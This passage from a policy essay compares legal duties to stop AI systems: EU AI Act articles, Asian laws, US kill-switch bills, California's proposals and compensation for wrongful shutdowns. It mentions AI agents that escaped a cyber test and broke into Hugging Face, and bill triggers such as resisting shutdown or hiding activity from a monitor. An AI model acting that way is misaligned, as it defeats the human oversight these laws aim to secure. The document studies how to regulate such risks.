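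### The EU AI Act's stopping duties

The AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a high-risk system between its provider, which is usually the developer, and its deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the person overseeing it can halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also stop using the system, at least temporarily, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

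An employer that notices its hiring program rejects nearly everyone over fifty must suspend the program and inform the provider and the national authority. Other employers may keep using it until they notice the problem, the provider acts, or the authority steps in. The authority would normally give the provider up to 15 working days to act before imposing its own restrictions. Providers and deployers that neglect their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two.

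These duties do not apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone significantly changes their design.

*The Law of Stop* finds a more basic weakness in the Act, which sets out who must tell whom about a danger but not the order in which they must act, and requires nobody to confirm that the system has stopped. National authorities can order a system off the market but have no power over its stop button. The duty to act can also move away from the party best able to carry it out. A company that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, even if the original developer still runs the model.

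Perez also objects that deployers decide for themselves whether they have reason to suspend a system, and that they depend on instructions the provider wrote. This is a serious weakness while the system is running, but it matters less afterwards, because an authority could find that an employer with 200 complaints on file had reason to suspend the program, whatever its managers believed at the time.

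The European Commission has a separate power to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot.

### Forty instruments, seven with binding requirements

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

| Instrument | Who must or may act | What triggers the stop |
|---|---|---|
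| EU AI Act | Overseer, deployer or provider; authorities can take a system or model off the market | A risk to people or a breach of the rules |
| South Korea's informatization law | The head of any central government agency may require a developer, provider or user to act | Imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea's AI law | The science minister may order a company to end a violation | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation |
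| Vietnam's AI law | Developer or provider; a government agency can also order suspension or recall | A serious incident |
| China's generative AI rules | Provider must stop illegal content; regulators may suspend the service | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a problem |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Provider must limit or stop the service; regulators may also order a stop | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a problem |
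| California's AI Transparency Act | Provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has changed the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made |

Only the EU, Vietnamese and first South Korean laws provide a way to stop a running system. The others mostly end a service or someone's right to use it. South Korea's informatization law is better in that the company doesn't decide whether the danger is serious enough, but Perez doubts that the law would work in an emergency because no particular agency has the job. Davis station had a similar problem, since everyone was allowed to press the button but nobody did.

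The figure of seven out of forty understates how common binding requirements are in law. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or companies' own commitments, which usually aren't legally binding. If the chatbot laws are counted as one, and the standards, commitments and three international texts are left out, seven of 16 instruments contain a binding requirement. Perez also excluded rules for existing activities that now use AI, such as driving, so his count omits Germany's technical supervisor.

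It is harder to dismiss Perez's finding that none of the instruments covers the servers, processors or electricity supply that an AI agent runs on, or coordinates a stop across several of these. He also found that the frontier safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying a model's development or release, but not for stopping a model already in use.

### The American proposals

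US lawmakers have proposed several ways to fill the gap. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, are sponsoring the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which reached the US House of Representatives in July. In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy would leave control of the switch with the companies.

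The Stop Rogue AI Act mainly concerns the organisations whose networks agents enter. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to publish standards and guidelines for AI agents. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model.

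On November 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations from a panel of four experts. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel recommends letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut those systems down, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

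| Proposal | Who decides to stop | Trigger | Consequence of failing to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security may order a company to use the stop it must maintain | Resistance to shutdown, concealment, loss of control, or at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Fine of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developer | A system that people can no longer control, as Kennedy describes it | Kennedy's reported remarks name none |
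| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisation with the agent on its network | A rogue or dangerous agent | NIST guidelines don't normally carry penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Fine of up to $10 million per violation per day; criminal penalties if deliberate |
| California recommendations | Developer first, then state officials | A dangerous system that the company refuses to contain | For the legislature to decide |

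The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary act even if nobody had been hurt, for example after a system hid what it was doing from a monitor. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the bill more narrowly, as a response to catastrophic harm by a deployed model.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". If the attack on Hugging Face happened again, OpenAI could argue that the agents were still being tested. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents broke into another company's systems. Congress should settle this before passing the bill, since the attack is one of the clearest examples of what such a law might need to cover.

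The bill applies to AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. A new company could therefore train a very capable model and remain exempt until the year after its sales reached that level. The Secretary could change these definitions to cover such a company, but would first have to know about it.

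### Where the bills stood

Kennedy tried to pass his bill quickly on September 16, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from the office of the bill's sponsor, says the Stop Rogue AI Act was introduced on September 9. The AI Kill Switch Act had gone to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity.

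By mid-September, Congress had essentially no time left to act before the November elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). None of the federal bills had become law by mid-November. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

California's recommendations were not yet bills either, because legislators could not introduce any until December 7. But the recommendations' prospects looked better, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

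Federal law could still limit what California does. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. That would seem to rule out the 48-hour reporting deadline. The summary doesn't mention state shutdown orders in this context, so it is less clear whether the Act would block them.

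### Should a company or the government hold the switch?

The strongest arguments for company control are speed and knowledge. Developers can see what their models are doing, and their engineers know which servers to disconnect. A government official who learns of a fast attack from the news will probably be too late. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use a shutdown power immediately against cyber intrusions, and more likely to use it wrongly.

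But a company that stops its model loses money. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, which a ten-day suspension would prevent. The suspension would cost the developer $30 million in lost sales and its customers another $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million, so stopping is worth the total cost of $80 million. But if the developer expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, continuing costs it $25 million on average, less than the $30 million it would lose by stopping, so it will keep the model running.

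Officials can also order a suspension that does more damage than it prevents. If the chance of harm is 1%, the expected harm is only $20 million, less than the $80 million cost of the suspension. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but not for that cost, might order the suspension anyway. Officials may also have political reasons for stopping a particular company's model. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the AI Kill Switch Act.

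Experience with Fable 5 supports this concern. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) says that the departure of key White House officials has raised questions about whether AI decisions depend on a few people's personalities. It cites the Treasury Secretary, who reportedly handled Amazon's concerns about Anthropic although he does not directly oversee AI testing. The government had no dedicated power to stop a model, so it had to use an export control order. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* calls governments' legal grounds for shutting down technology "muddled and fragmented".

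That is a reason to write a narrower law, because without one, officials would remain free to use export controls again. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still claim to be acting for another reason.

Paul objected over what a stop should cover, asking whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds would exempt most small developers, but a hospital's software might depend on a large model that the bill covers. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calls it "dangerously unclear" what a kill switch would shut off, who would pull it and when.

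In many refineries and chemical plants, a safety system halts the process when it detects hazardous conditions (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, *AI Kill Switches*, 2026), so neither the owner nor the government has to act first. AI companies could set automatic limits and also have staff who may stop a system without a manager's permission. The government could intervene if the company refused to act, as California's panel proposes. This would be slow if officials first had to prove the refusal in court, so they would need the power to issue a short-term order immediately and justify it afterwards.

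Deployers also need their own way to stop a system, and many don't seem to have one. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, a software company that sells security products, may have an interest in a high figure. Even if the true share were half as large, many organisations could not yet comply with a new legal duty.

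### Who pays when a stop was a mistake

Suspending a model can disrupt many businesses that had nothing to do with the danger. A security executive quoted by ITPro says small companies are at particular risk because they often depend on a single model. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the Act's rules, but it doesn't provide compensation for wrongful orders. It also doesn't specify whether people harmed because a model was stopped too late can sue its developer.

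Its appeal process also favours the government. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and the request counts as refused if no reply comes. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. If the suspension costs $8 million a day, as in the earlier example, taking the full two days to ask and five days to reply would cost the company $56 million.

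The FRONTIER Act has better safeguards. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. These limits reduce the damage from a mistaken order but don't decide who pays for that damage.

Under existing American law, companies have little chance of compensation when the government restricts what they do. The federal government is generally immune from claims over its officials' policy judgements. A company could argue that the government had taken its property and owed it compensation under the Constitution, but courts seldom accept this argument for temporary restrictions. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a ban of nearly three years on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle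 landowners to payment.

A private party that asks a federal court to stop another party's activity before trial must normally provide security, which can go to the other side if the order proves wrong. The federal government is exempt.

An order is wrongful only if the evidence available at the time did not support it. Officials should not have to pay whenever a feared disaster doesn't happen. In the example with a 5% chance of harm, the order is justified, even though 19 times out of 20 the model would have caused no disaster. If the government treated those 19 orders as wrongful, officials might stop giving orders they ought to give.

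When an order is wrongful in this sense, the government should compensate the developer and its customers for their losses. When the order is justified because the developer released a model carelessly, the developer should compensate its customers and bear its own loss.

The hardest case is when an order to stop a system was reasonable but turns out to have been unnecessary. The public benefits from the precaution, so arguably it should share the cost. British law similarly compensates farmers when officials slaughter their animals to contain foot-and-mouth disease, even if the animals were healthy. But fully compensating AI customers could be unwise, because a business that expects to recover every loss has little reason to keep a backup. A public fund could cover part of the loss and give priority to customers who could not reasonably have prepared.

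Some services need protection before a stop as well as compensation afterwards. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. This would reduce the harm from any stop, including one an attacker caused. It would also make officials less afraid to order a necessary stop.

A developer may also stop its own model by mistake. Its contracts may allow suspensions and limit what it owes customers, but a developer that fears lawsuits could still wait too long to stop a model. A law could protect it from claims when it stops a model on reasonable evidence, as long as it keeps records and investigates promptly. Without the record-keeping condition, a company could use a false safety alarm to escape an unprofitable contract.

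### Does a legal duty make the control view fairer?

A legal duty to stop a system would meet one of the five conditions for blaming someone who failed to stop it, because they could not claim that the job was not theirs. A good law can also help meet other conditions. The chemical-plant rule requires employers to tell operators when to act and train them to do it, so an operator who ignores a clear trigger has little excuse. But even with a legal duty, the colleague by the red button would have only one second to save the packer.

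A badly written duty could make misplaced blame worse. Under Article 14, for instance, a company could point to a stop button and a named overseer, then blame the overseer after an accident. Article 26 offers some protection because it requires the company to choose someone with the training and authority to do the job. An investigator should still check whether the overseer had enough time and information to act. A company that makes a clerk supervise 50 hiring decisions a minute has not given the clerk a realistic chance to stop the bad ones.

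A duty can also help victims who sue. In many US states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident. Obeying the law usually doesn't prove that a company was careful, because courts often treat safety rules as a minimum. This partly answers Thierer's fear that a kill-switch law would create a "false baseline of safety". Companies might still do only the minimum the law requires if they thought a lawsuit unlikely.

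The duty would be fairest if it applied first to the companies that have months to prepare. A rule could have required OpenAI to write down, before testing began, that staff must stop a cyber test as soon as agents leave their closed environment. Staff would then not have had to make a judgement under pressure when a security alert led them to the escaped agents two weeks before the attack, because they would have had an instruction to follow. If OpenAI had not written this instruction, it would have broken the rule before anyone had to decide whether to stop the test.
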